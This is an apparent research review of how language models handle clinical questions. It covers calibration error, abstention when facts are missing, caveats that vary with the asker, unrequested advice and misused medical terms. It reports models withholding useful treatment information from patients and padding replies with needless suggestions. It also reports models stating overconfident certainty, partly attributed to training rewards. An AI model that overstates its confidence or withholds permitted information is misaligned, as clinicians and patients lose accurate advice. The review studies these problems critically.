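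ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the total number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average stated confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 95%, and 48 of them (80%) are right, a gap of 0.15. It gives the other 40 with an average confidence of 70%, and 26 (65%) are right, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

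*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) measured expected calibration error (ECE) for six models on 2,000 Indian medical entrance exam questions from MedMCQA. The models rated their certainty from 0 to 100 after each answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE (0.060), followed by GPT-5 (0.063), and GPT-4o had the highest (0.127). Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration because it was overconfident.

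Error varied more by subject than by model. The average ranged from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Each subject had only 100 questions, so chance accounts for part of each score.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, regardless of which is higher. A model that was always right but claimed only 90% confidence would have an ECE of 0.10. Boie and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that an ECE of 0.10 means confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten.

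A low ECE can also be useless to a clinician. If a model is right 85% of the time and states 85% confidence for every answer, its ECE is zero, but a clinician can't use the stated confidence to decide which answers to check. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) gives evidence of this problem. Two open-weight models were strongly overconfident on exam questions, and rescaling their probabilities with a single number removed most of the error. But letting a model skip the questions where its confidence was lowest helped substantially only for the most accurate model.

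### When the facts or the right answer are missing

Exam questions normally contain everything needed to answer them, but questions from a clinic are often incomplete, like the one from the clinical officer with a single eGFR result. Several studies in 2026 therefore removed information from questions, or warned that some was missing, to see how models would respond.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 MedMCQA questions, with no warning or with one of three warnings that the details might be incomplete. Even the strongest warning made little difference. GPT-5 was right 82.8% of the time without a warning and 83.6% with the strongest, while its average confidence moved from 80.9% to 79.8%, so it was slightly underconfident in both cases. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, was right about half the time but reported average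 confidence of at least 97%.

The researchers regard this steady confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty. That criticism is fair for Mistral-7B. But GPT-5 had little reason to express less confidence, because the researchers had only added a warning and had not removed any facts.

In their other experiment, they replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38.2% of the time and GPT-5 19.2%. GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69.1%, and wrong answers given with more than 80% confidence made up 18.6% of its replies, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 therefore gave more wrong answers than GPT-4o but reported lower confidence in them, which would help only clinicians who saw the confidence scores.

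A model that had worked out the deleted answer could also reasonably reject the replacement option, "insufficient information", as untrue, because the question still contained as much information as before. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models with three different ways to decline, each of which avoided a wrong answer. On difficult real cases from the JAMA medical journals, GPT-5.2 picked "None of the Above" about half the time when it was the correct choice. The rate fell to 25% when the only way to decline was "I don't know", and to 20% when it was "I need assistance".

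Guo and colleagues use the term "humility deficit" for the gap between how often a model finds the right answer when it is listed and how often it declines when it isn't. In several model families, larger models had a wider gap because accuracy improved faster than the ability to decline. When the researchers offered "I don't know" alongside "None of the Above", the 17 models chose "I don't know" in only 5–9% of cases on average, and GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 1%.

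Another study, *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026), found more benefit in giving models an option to abstain. It used conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers. The researchers set aside 30% of the questions to choose a probability cutoff for including answers, so that the set would contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. A set with more than one answer indicates doubt. Adding an option to abstain generally enlarged the sets and led to safer abstention. Deleting key facts from the question had a much smaller effect, and neither larger models nor more elaborate prompts helped much.

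Some of that growth may come from the method, since an extra option gives the set one more possible member. But the weak response to missing facts is a concern however uncertainty is measured. A clinician who forgets to mention a patient's other drugs will not also remind the model that it may decline to answer.

### Missing information in conversation

Multiple-choice tests can't show how a model words a reply. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, took 50 conversations from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations for testing models, and cut off the second half of the user's last message in each. A model could respond well by pointing out the gap, qualifying its advice or asking a question. A confident, definite answer counted as over-commitment. Other language models did most of the judging.

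The same four models also took multiple-choice tests in which either the right answer or the description of the patient was missing. The table shows how often each model over-committed in conversation and how often it picked a wrong option on these tests when it should have declined to answer.

| Model | Conversation, GPT-5.5 as judge | Conversation, judges from other companies | Right answer removed | Patient description removed |
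|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% | 18% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% | 12% | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% | 6% | 15% |

Claude Opus 4.8 did best in conversation and worst in both multiple-choice tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash did worst in conversation and best when the right answer was missing. The exact order is uncertain with 50 conversations and 100 exam questions, but how well a model abstains in an exam is a poor guide to how cautiously it writes.

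The multiple-choice rates are much lower than those for GPT-5 in the earlier test. Newer models may have improved, but Afrasyab also told the models that declining might be the best choice and, when the right answer was missing, offered the more accurate wording "None of the other answers is correct".

The measured rate of over-commitment depended heavily on the judge. GPT-5.5 found over-commitment in 14% of its own replies, while judges from the other three companies found it in 30%. Two independent clinicians, who didn't know which model had written each reply, then rated 50 of the replies. One accepted 52% as suitably cautious and the other 70%, whereas the four AI judges accepted between 66% and 84%.

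Some of the cuts were poor tests of caution. Of the 33 different prompts behind those 50 replies, 14 were still answerable after the cut, and 7 asked for administrative or rewriting help instead of a clinical decision. Excluding both kinds did not improve the models' results, as the stricter clinician accepted only 46% of the remaining replies.

More caution isn't always better. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, a commentary on software that helps draft guidelines, warns that a system that defers too readily could withhold well-supported recommendations and delay care. It advises basing the decision to defer on the model's confidence in its own work, not just on the quality of the evidence. A model with high confidence that a recommendation is weak should therefore give the recommendation and label it as weak.

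### Fewer caveats for clinicians

Models' caution also depends on who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) audited treatment advice from 41 models using 19 mental-health cases, each written in three versions, as if from a clinician, a relative or the patient. Each prompt paired a case with one of five questions about treatment, and the audit collected 35,055 replies.

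The models recommended consulting a professional in 66% of replies to clinicians and 95% of replies to relatives and patients. They included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not a doctor, in 6% and 14% of these replies. The difference in how often they recommended a professional varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 18% of replies to clinicians and 86% of replies to patients, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 93% and 94%.

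A language model counted the referrals, and the human reviewers who checked its work often disagreed with one another about what counted as a referral. The percentages are therefore approximate, but all 41 models made referrals less often for clinicians.

Much of this looks like a fair adjustment. A psychiatrist gains little from being told to see a professional, and routine disclaimers take a busy reader's time away from the advice. The models were still cautious about the treatments themselves. All 169 replies to clinicians that mentioned deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder reserved it for patients whose illness had not responded to other treatment. Across all three groups, 539 of the 541 replies that mentioned a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) for anxiety warned of dependence, set a time limit or said that it was not a first choice.

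A drawback of the more guarded replies to patients was that they often left out lisdexamfetamine, the only drug that the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what it would recommend, the model suggested the drug in 92% of replies to clinicians but only 18% of replies to patients.

The argument for calling it a fault starts with the fact that "clinician" covers many kinds of practitioner. The clinical officer in the metformin example might need a reminder to ask a specialist, and so might a surgeon with a question about psychiatric drugs. A model that can't check who is asking has to guess from the text, and Flathers and colleagues point out that this makes the model easy to fool and may lead it to treat some people unfairly. They do not settle whether advice should vary with the asker.

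Their test also can't isolate the effect of the asker's job, because the versions differed in how often they named the diagnosis. In the 17 cases that described a disorder, the clinician's version named the diagnosis every time, the relative's six times and the patient's seven. Someone with undiagnosed symptoms has a better reason to see a professional, regardless of who asks.

Advice to many clinicians can reasonably leave out a referral, but it should state the strength of the evidence, because clinicians need that to weigh the advice, whatever their training. The audit did not compare wording with guideline grades, but it found that 47% of replies about therapy described an option as "evidence-based" and 26% used the phrase "gold standard", while rarely citing a guideline body. Clinicians can't tell from either phrase whether a panel made a strong or a weak recommendation.

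### Do models know how strong the evidence is?

A model might overstate weak evidence because it lacks the information that the evidence is weak. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open-weight models to grade the evidence for clinical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. The typical model was right 22% of the time, slightly worse than the 25% expected from guessing. A simple statistical program trained to predict the grades from the models' internal activity was right 47% of the time.

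That gap may not mean that the models represent the strength of evidence without stating it. A program that looked only at the words of each claim separated the grades better than the one that read the models' internal activity, so most of the internal signal was probably vocabulary. Artificially strengthening or weakening that signal changed how certain the models sounded no more than a random change did.

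The test was also much harder than grading a well-known guideline. Of the 20,611 graded claims, 19,870 were findings from individual trials, which Tayebi Arasteh graded by ranking them on an automatic risk-of-bias score. One sentence about a trial's result gives a model little information for inferring that grade.

Models seem to do better with published recommendations. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-4o-mini answered questions about American Heart Association guidelines with 94.0% accuracy. When asked to score the strength of recommendations, it gave its lowest average score to those the guidelines classed as weak. GPT-5's improvement under the longer colorectal prompt also suggests it had usable information about the grades. Lack of knowledge is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for overconfident wording about major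 guidelines.

### Source texts, training and prompts

One proposed cause is that models imitate assertive writing. Medical texts contain many plain commands, including the ungraded practice points in the kidney guideline, and summaries often drop a recommendation's grade. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by changing a model's training texts and then measuring how firm its advice was.

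Some indirect evidence comes from software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 62,811 sections of such drafts with the final notes that clinicians at the University of California signed. They looked for hedges, words such as "likely" or "possibly" that signal uncertainty. In the passages that clinicians reworded, 4,803 sections went from no hedges to some, and 3,135 went from some to none. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people may hedge less consistently in conversation than in medical writing, so a draft based on speech could sound more certain.

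The effect may be smaller than it looks. Clinicians' replacement passages contained 49% more hedges than the originals, but they were also about 43% longer. Longer passages tend to contain more of the words on the researchers' list, most of which signal uncertainty. The passages also came from notes about what had happened in a visit, not advice about what to do.

A second explanation is that training rewards confidence. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of replies, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident reply with a small error over an accurate one full of hedges, so the model learns to assert. Guo and colleagues also say this kind of training makes models reluctant to decline. Neither work compares a model trained on such ratings with one trained without them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated*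 (2026) reviews earlier research that did find the expected overconfidence, including a study in which models stated an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes an experiment outside medicine that comes closer to testing the cause of overconfidence. Researchers trained models to answer questions and state their confidence, using different rules for awarding points. Some rules tended to produce overconfident models and others underconfident ones.

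A simple case shows how a scoring rule can do this. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right and states a confidence c. If it earns c points for a correct answer and loses nothing for a wrong one, its expected score is p × c. The best policy is to claim 100% every time, even when p is low. If it instead pays the squared penalty used in the Brier score, its expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

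which is smallest when c equals p. Honesty is then the best policy. Training can therefore cause overconfidence in stated percentages, but the experiment did not examine whether it also turns "consider" into "must" in medical advice.

A third possible cause is the prompt. Asking for "the most appropriate" management encourages one firm answer, and the developers of the NHS medication tool went further by telling their model that "consider" was too vague. The colorectal study is the most direct test, since the same model gave better-worded replies to the same cases when the prompt asked for them. But the longer prompt still requested the most appropriate approach, so the study showed that an instruction about evidence can correct the wording, but not whether asking for a single best option had caused the problem. To test that, researchers would have to ask about the same cases with a neutral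 question, such as what the options are, without mentioning evidence.

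## When is unrequested advice a fault?

The clinical officer in the metformin example asked only whether the dose suited an eGFR of 38, but a good reply would also have said that the blood test needed repeating. Going beyond the question is therefore not a fault in itself. Models do it in several ways, some easier to defend than others.

### Four ways of going too far

A model may answer a wider question than the clinician asked. For *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) had doctors review a model that answers questions about hospital patients. In one comment, a doctor complained that a reply went on to discuss two kinds of lung scan and an ultrasound of the heart, which the question wasn't about. Another comment was about a reply that went beyond the question to cover tests for inflammatory joint disease, gout, blood infection, thin bones and nerve damage.

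A model asked for a treatment plan can appropriately recommend more, but it can still add tests or drugs that the patient doesn't need. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025) describes a hypertension case in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, recommended two blood-pressure drugs together with two drugs to lower blood fats. The patient did not need the combination, and it went against the guidelines. The redundant plans that Hou and colleagues counted in their hospital test show the same kind of excess. But most models in the general-practice benchmark also left out detail on hypertension, advising a low-sodium diet without giving a daily limit.

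Language models can also add recommendations to a summary or explanation that should only report. In *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)*, Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025) used the records of 30,021 Swedish patients with heart failure to build a statistical model that predicts death within a year, to help doctors decide who could have care at home. GPT-4.1 then wrote four pieces of text for each patient. Two explained how certain the prediction was and how to read a chart of its costs, and the other two suggested how to reduce the uncertainty and the patient's future risks.

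A clinician who had helped to develop the method reviewed the texts for ten invented patients. The explanation of certainty scored best, with 4.70 out of 5 for reliability and 4.20 for accuracy, but the clinician still found unsupported advice in it. The text on future risks, which was meant to give advice, scored 2.60 and 1.70. Yu and colleagues sorted the problems into 11 categories, and the five most common included both unrequested advice and overly prescriptive advice about minor details. One clinician's review of ten invented patients can't establish how often this happens in practice. Two outside specialists liked the explanations overall, though they found some too long in complex cases.

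A stray suggestion in a patient's record can end up in later summaries. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested this by inserting possible diagnoses into patients' records and having language models summarise the result. In a small pilot, one clinician checked 24 of these insertions against the full records and judged that 14 had no support there. Seven of the 14 appeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought five of those seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. A reader of such a summary would have little reason to suspect that the diagnosis began as a guess.

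The remaining way a model can go too far is to give advice before asking for facts that the advice depends on. A reviewer who looks only for digressions would miss this fault, because the advice may be on the topic the clinician raised. The 42 cases of premature action in the NHS medication reviews are examples of this.

### Complete lists or short answers

Doctors don't agree on how much a model should add. The clearest evidence comes from the review by Nagar and colleagues, who tested a model called CLR-voyance-8B. They had trained it on real hospital records, each cut off at some point during the patient's stay. A second language model, which could see what happened afterwards, wrote a question about each case and a marking scheme for the answer. The score, which also served as the reward in training, was

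score = (points for all criteria the reply met) / (total of the positive points available)

with the result held between 0 and 1. Some criteria carry negative points, to penalise unsafe content.

This formula encourages a model to add suggestions. Suppose a reply earns 45 of 60 possible positive points, for a score of 0.75. If the model adds five more suggestions and one meets an 8-point criterion, the score rises to 0.88. The other four don't lower the score unless a negative criterion covers them. The 230 marked cases in the review had roughly 2,500 criteria, but only 71 were negative, and the doctors considered just 27 of those relevant. CLR-voyance-8B's replies averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5, and Nagar and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward.

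Two orthopaedic surgeons reviewed spine cases and two family doctors reviewed obesity cases, and they left 387 written comments while marking. Asked for a general opinion, one surgeon praised the long replies for listing treatments for every possible diagnosis so that the clinician could choose among them, explaining that "missing something is medical negligence".

One of the family doctors found the same habit burdensome. The main point often came only after several paragraphs, and the doctor wanted it at the start. The doctor also objected to ordering as many tests as possible when resources are limited, and suggested that the model highlight the crucial tests and mark the rest as optional.

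Twelve of the 387 comments were complaints about tangents beyond the scope of the question, ten were about unnecessary antibiotics, and another 54 were about rambling "thinking aloud" that the model had left in its answer. All of these came from the family-medicine side, where one doctor wrote most of the 387 comments (275 by one count in the paper and 343 by another) and the other wrote only one. Twelve in 387 is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model went beyond the question, and the surgeons may not have mentioned tangents partly because they wrote so little.

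The doctors also compared replies from CLR-voyance-8B and GPT-5 without knowing which was which. The surgeons preferred CLR-voyance-8B 85.6% of the time, and the family doctors preferred it 48.0% of the time. In this and similar comparisons with other models, when the two surgeons agreed on a winner, they nearly always chose the longer reply.

This may be weaker support for long lists than it looks, because the surgeons' median decision times were only 13 and 18 seconds. Nobody can read 8,300 characters in that time, so the surgeons may have been responding to how complete the replies looked. When they marked individual criteria, they passed the model on 55.6% of the accuracy criteria, compared with 75.8% for the family doctors. The two groups saw different patients, so differences between the cases could explain some of that gap.

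A long reply can still leave out important facts about the patient. The doctors raised the patient's existing drugs or possible interactions with them in 27 comments, and the model had met the relevant criterion in only 14.8% of these. One reply listed several medicines but not the aspirin and clopidogrel that the patient had already been prescribed. Another did not take into account that the patient was 91.

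### Replies written for patients

Two further studies measured the drawbacks of surplus advice more directly, although both concern text meant for patients, who can't skip irrelevant advice as easily as doctors can. But doctors in the first study had to read and correct the text before anyone could send it, so that study also gives some idea of the burden on clinicians.

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model how to revise its draft. Answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters, about the length of a short sentence, while those based on drafts averaged 335 to 352.

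Surgeons who could edit the draft directly changed only 34 of 144 drafts, but they usually shortened the ones they changed, cutting the average length from 356 characters to 264. Across both ways of editing, surgeons made 63 deletions and 43 additions. They almost always removed closing lines such as "consult your doctor". Clinicians get similar lines when they ask the questions themselves. In the mental-health audit by Flathers and colleagues, models recommended consulting a professional in 56% of replies to clinicians about therapy and 58% of those about medication.

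Cutting unneeded text from the drafts took surgeons nearly as much time as the drafts had saved. Surgeons spent an average of 28 seconds per question when they could edit a draft, compared with 52 seconds when they wrote the answer themselves. But they averaged 50 seconds on the drafts they changed. One surgeon called the drafts a "maze of information" and said it was hard to decide what to delete and where to add something.

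Even so, the longer answers were better on the whole. Other surgeons in the study, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated those based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with 7 of the directly edited ones and 5 of those revised by instruction. The extra text included some clutter, but also information that a busy surgeon would have left out.

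Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) examine advice that comes too early in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*. In May 2024, they sent the same scripted messages to seven chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and later had 17 licensed therapists reply to those messages. One script described a conflict between a man's girlfriend and his parents. The other began with depression and social anxiety and led to suicidal thoughts.

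| Average per participant | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Requests for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |

The therapists then read conversations with three of the chatbots (ChatGPT, Pi and Replika) without being told which was which. They found the advice on the family conflict too directive and given too early. One pointed out that the chatbot had no information about whether the couple had met last week or three years ago. Another compared the tone to that of a trainee who tells clients what to do out of eagerness to help.

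In the suicide script, the therapists complained instead that the chatbots were not directive enough. They wanted firm instructions to call for help and direct questions about whether the person had a plan, but the chatbots offered gentle suggestions. Only three of the seven gave a telephone number. A rule that models should always be less directive would have made these replies worse.

The scripts were fixed, so asking a question never brought new information. The therapists faced the same restriction as the chatbots but still asked about twice as many questions. Their standards only partly apply to advice for clinicians. Therapists hold back partly because they want clients to reach their own conclusions, whereas a clinical officer who asks about a dose wants to know the dose. The need to establish the facts first still applies, unless the danger is so urgent that waiting would be worse.

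### The case for saying more

A model that gave only the advice requested might do more harm than one that gave too much. The main evidence is NOHARM, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues. In its 2025 version, omissions made up 76.6% of severely harmful errors. The share is above 80% in a larger 2026 version, which covers 20 well-known models and four clinical search tools that look up medical sources before answering.

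The cases came from Stanford's record system. Doctors changed some details to protect patients' identities, and specialists checked the result. For each case, eight language models proposed actions a doctor might take, both good and bad. The team merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions across 100 cases. Three physicians then scored every action from 1 to 9 for how far its benefits outweighed its harms.

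| Physicians' score for an action | If the model recommends it | If the model leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | No harm | Severe harm by omission |
| 8 | No harm | Moderate harm by omission |
| 7 | No harm | Mild harm by omission |
| 4 to 6 (uncertain) | No harm counted | No harm counted |
| 3 | Mild harm by commission | No harm |
| 2 | Moderate harm by commission | No harm |
| 1 | Severe harm by commission | No harm |

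An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Another language model compares each reply with the list of actions, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (average kappa of 0.804, compared with 0.784 between physicians).

The main score combines precision, the share of a model's recommendations that the physicians considered appropriate, with recall, the share of appropriate actions that the model recommended. Both give more weight to actions with more serious consequences. The combination is known as F1:

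F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.72. If it makes more suggestions, and precision drops to 0.8 while recall rises to 0.7, it scores 0.75. Nearly all the models had lower recall than precision, and such a model can raise its score by making more suggestions if enough of the added ones are sound.

Wu and colleagues found that recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they tested. The models' rates ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%.

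Doctors left things out too. In the 2025 tests, ten physicians did worse than the average model on completeness and worse than the best model on safety. They were no better or worse at avoiding unsuitable recommendations. For the 2026 version, 101 American generalists each wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 available, and two with any tool they liked. They scored higher when they could use AI, but still lower than the leading models working alone.

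The doctors' plans omitted many of GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions. Wu and colleagues estimate that if the doctors had added all of its suggestions, including the bad ones, the resulting plans would have scored higher than both their original plans and the model. By this measure, the useful suggestions outweighed the poor ones.

However, NOHARM does not directly test unrequested advice, because it treats each reply as a comprehensive consultation. One of the prompts asked both models and doctors for a consultation of that kind, so a reply that omits an action leaves out part of what was requested. A clinician who wants to check a dose has asked for much less, and the benchmark can't show how much the model should offer beyond that.

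The scoring also makes omissions easier to find than clutter. The grading model often counted an action as missing if the reply only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without putting them in a written plan. But a needless, harmless test would usually score between 4 and 6, which could lower a model's precision but would not count as a harmful error. The physicians had instructions to ignore financial cost and strain on the health system, and nobody measured how long a reply took to read.

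In the 2025 tests, the number of actions a model recommended per case did not correlate with its number of harmful errors. Safety tended to be highest at a moderate level of restraint. Prompting for less restraint made GPT-5 safer but Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe. In 2026, a prompt that encouraged complete answers helped the general-purpose models but lowered the scores of the clinical search tools. Wu and colleagues suggest that the makers of these tools had already carefully tuned the tools' instructions.

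*IatroBench* (2026) also scores the two kinds of harm separately, and models rank differently on each. GPT-5.2 had the lowest score for harmful statements, at 0.09, and Mistral the highest, at 0.61. Ranking models only on those scores would reward withholding useful information. The researchers suspect that training penalises harmful statements more than unhelpful silence. That fits their results, but they did not test it, and their related prediction that models with more intense safety training would withhold more was wrong.

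### How many needless suggestions is one omission worth?

A simple calculation can put the two sides together. The figures here are invented. Suppose a model adds unrequested suggestions to its replies, and a share p of them point to something important that the clinician has overlooked. Reading each suggestion takes t minutes. The clinician acts on a share a of the useful ones, and orders a test in response to a share f of the needless ones. Each needless test takes up c minutes of staff time, including the time to deal with the result. The staff time spent for each omission caught is then

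time = (t + (1 − p) × f × c) / (p × a)

Suppose reading a suggestion takes 10 seconds and a needless test takes 20 minutes. Suppose also that clinicians act on half of the useful suggestions and order a test after 5% of the needless ones.

| Share of suggestions that are useful | Needless tests per omission caught | Staff time per omission caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.9 | 3 hours 51 minutes |
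| 1 in 20 | 1.9 | 45 minutes |
| 1 in 10 | 0.9 | 21 minutes |

Nearly four hours is well spent if the omission would have led to a stroke, but not if it was a missing reminder to drink more water. The same trade-off applies to harm. Suppose that one needless test in 1,000 causes serious harm, perhaps because a false alarm leads to an operation. In the top row, catching one omission then carries about a 1% risk of seriously harming someone else, so on safety grounds alone, the extra suggestions are worthwhile only if more than about one in 100 of the omissions they catch would have caused serious harm. In the bottom row, the threshold is roughly one in 1,100.

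The top row is probably too optimistic, because clinicians who see 99 needless suggestions for every useful one may stop paying attention. If they acted on only 10% of the useful suggestions and ordered tests after 1% of the needless ones, they would order fewer needless tests in total. But they would still have to read every suggestion, so each omission caught would take about six hours of staff time.

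Unrequested advice is easier to justify when it is likely to matter and quick to check. In the metformin case, asking whether the man is acutely ill meets both conditions, because the question takes seconds to read and the answer could turn a routine adjustment into an emergency. Advice to repeat the blood test also meets them, but the suggestion to start empagliflozin is much harder to justify because it rests on an unconfirmed diagnosis. The family doctor's preferred layout would also help, because a clinician who gets the answer first can stop reading sooner, and a test marked as optional is easier to decline. Developers can also limit the model's task, but a strict limit would block useful additions too.

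Few real figures exist for this trade-off, but *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a review of Kenyan records, counted both benefits and harms. In 118 encounters (8.0%), the clinician's first notes contained a risk that the final version fully removed. The tool gave actively harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts changes to the notes and the second counts advice, whether or not anyone followed it. Neither includes the time clinicians spent reading comments that made no difference.

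## How do models misuse medical terms?

A wrong medical term is easier to miss than unrequested advice, because the sentence around it can still read well. A model may misread an abbreviation, invent a word, confuse two related terms, choose a label more specific than the findings support, or understate a finding when putting it into plain language.

### Misread abbreviations

Clinicians write shorthand for colleagues who know the local conventions, and a model may misinterpret it. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues, 2026) compared 63 German outpatient notes, translated into English, with versions that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote for patients. One note recorded a prescription for "Escitalopram 20mg n3". In Germany, N3 is a pack size, but the rewritten note gave the dose as 20 mg three times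 a day. People normally take this antidepressant once a day, so anyone who relied on the rewritten note could triple the dose. Another rewritten note changed psychotherapy to physical therapy, so a colleague might conclude that the patient was getting no psychological treatment.

Three psychiatrists counted 134 errors in 20 of the rewritten notes. Twelve errors involved abbreviations or terminology, and these appeared in half of the notes. Speculation was much more common, with 55 errors. These counts are rough because the psychiatrists' agreement (0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha) was just below the usual minimum of 0.67. GPT-3.5 was also an old model by the time the results appeared. Translation may have made "n3" harder to interpret, because it put a German convention into an English sentence.

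A wrongly expanded abbreviation can also look routine. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the American hospital group Providence, gives an example in The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025). A doctor who writes "ASA 325 mg qd" means a daily aspirin, but ASA can also refer to an assessment used in anaesthesia. Shah worries that doctors who have seen software expand the phrase correctly many times will stop reading the expansion and miss an error.

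People misread abbreviations too. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* (2025) cites a 2011 Australian study in which hospital staff correctly interpreted only 43% of common abbreviations in surgical admission notes. In a 2015 study from Sydney, up to 47% of family doctors misread common abbreviations from discharge letters. But a doctor who is unsure can phone whoever wrote the note, whereas GPT-3.5 gave a single reading with no sign of doubt in the psychiatric examples.

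### Invented words and confused terms

A 2024 paper introducing Google's medical model Med-Gemini included a head scan report that mentioned an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood, but the brain has no basilar ganglia. The term mixes the names of the basal ganglia, which help to control movement, and the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem. Doctors typically treat strokes in the two very differently.

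Neurologist Bryan Moore noticed the error. According to The Verge, Google first changed the word to "basal" in its announcement without saying so, then restored the original after Moore complained publicly. In a caption added to the announcement, *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini*, Corrado and Barral (2024) call "basilar" a common mis-transcription that the model learned from its training data, and maintain that it doesn't change the report's meaning.

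If they are right about the cause, the model copied a human mistake instead of inventing a term. A neurologist could also work out the intended meaning, since arteries don't have ganglia. But none of the paper's more than 50 authors corrected the word before publication, and a reader who knows less about the brain might well assume that the wrong word in the phrase is the correct one.

Confusing two real terms is harder to spot, because a spelling check or dictionary can't reveal the mistake. *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports* (2025) tested models on the German codes for operations, using reports of surgery for meningioma, a tumour of the brain's lining. The models' most common error was to add a code for cranioplasty, the repair of a skull defect, when the surgeons had only put back the bone they had removed to reach the tumour. The extra code leads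 to a bill that insurers' reviewers can challenge, and it records an operation that the patient never had.

### The Mainz tumour-board study

At a tumour board, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists agree on how to treat a patient's cancer. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (August 2026), the board at the university hospital in Mainz, Germany, tried two small models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, on 17 patients' cases. The models ran on an ordinary laptop so that no patient data left the hospital. They received what doctors submit to the board, including scan and pathology reports and earlier treatment. The prompt asked for advice of up to 100 words, based mainly on German guidelines, but the researchers did not supply the guidelines.

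The board reached its own decision before seeing the models' advice. An ethics committee allowed the board to change that decision only if a model's advice revealed something the members had overlooked or misjudged. The members then rated each model's advice on anonymous forms.

| Result | gemma-3-12b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that called the content potentially hazardous | 25 of 93 (27%) | 14 of 83 (17%) |
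| Ratings that found the advice could improve the decision | 28 of 93 (30%) | 19 of 83 (23%) |
| Median adequacy, from 1 to 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Patients for whom the model and board agreed on whether to aim for a cure | 16 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| Patients for whom the model listed the board's first-line treatment at all | 10 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
| Patients for whom the model also put that treatment first | 6 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
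| Median length of the advice | 256 words | 105 words |

The hazard percentages are shares of ratings, not of patients. A median of six members rated each output, so one bad answer could produce several "hazardous" ratings. The definition of "hazardous" was also broad, covering any advice that contradicted guidelines or could delay a diagnosis. The difference between the models was statistically significant, but the calculation did not account for several ratings concerning the same patient. The researchers estimate that a proper comparison of hazards would need about 150 patients.

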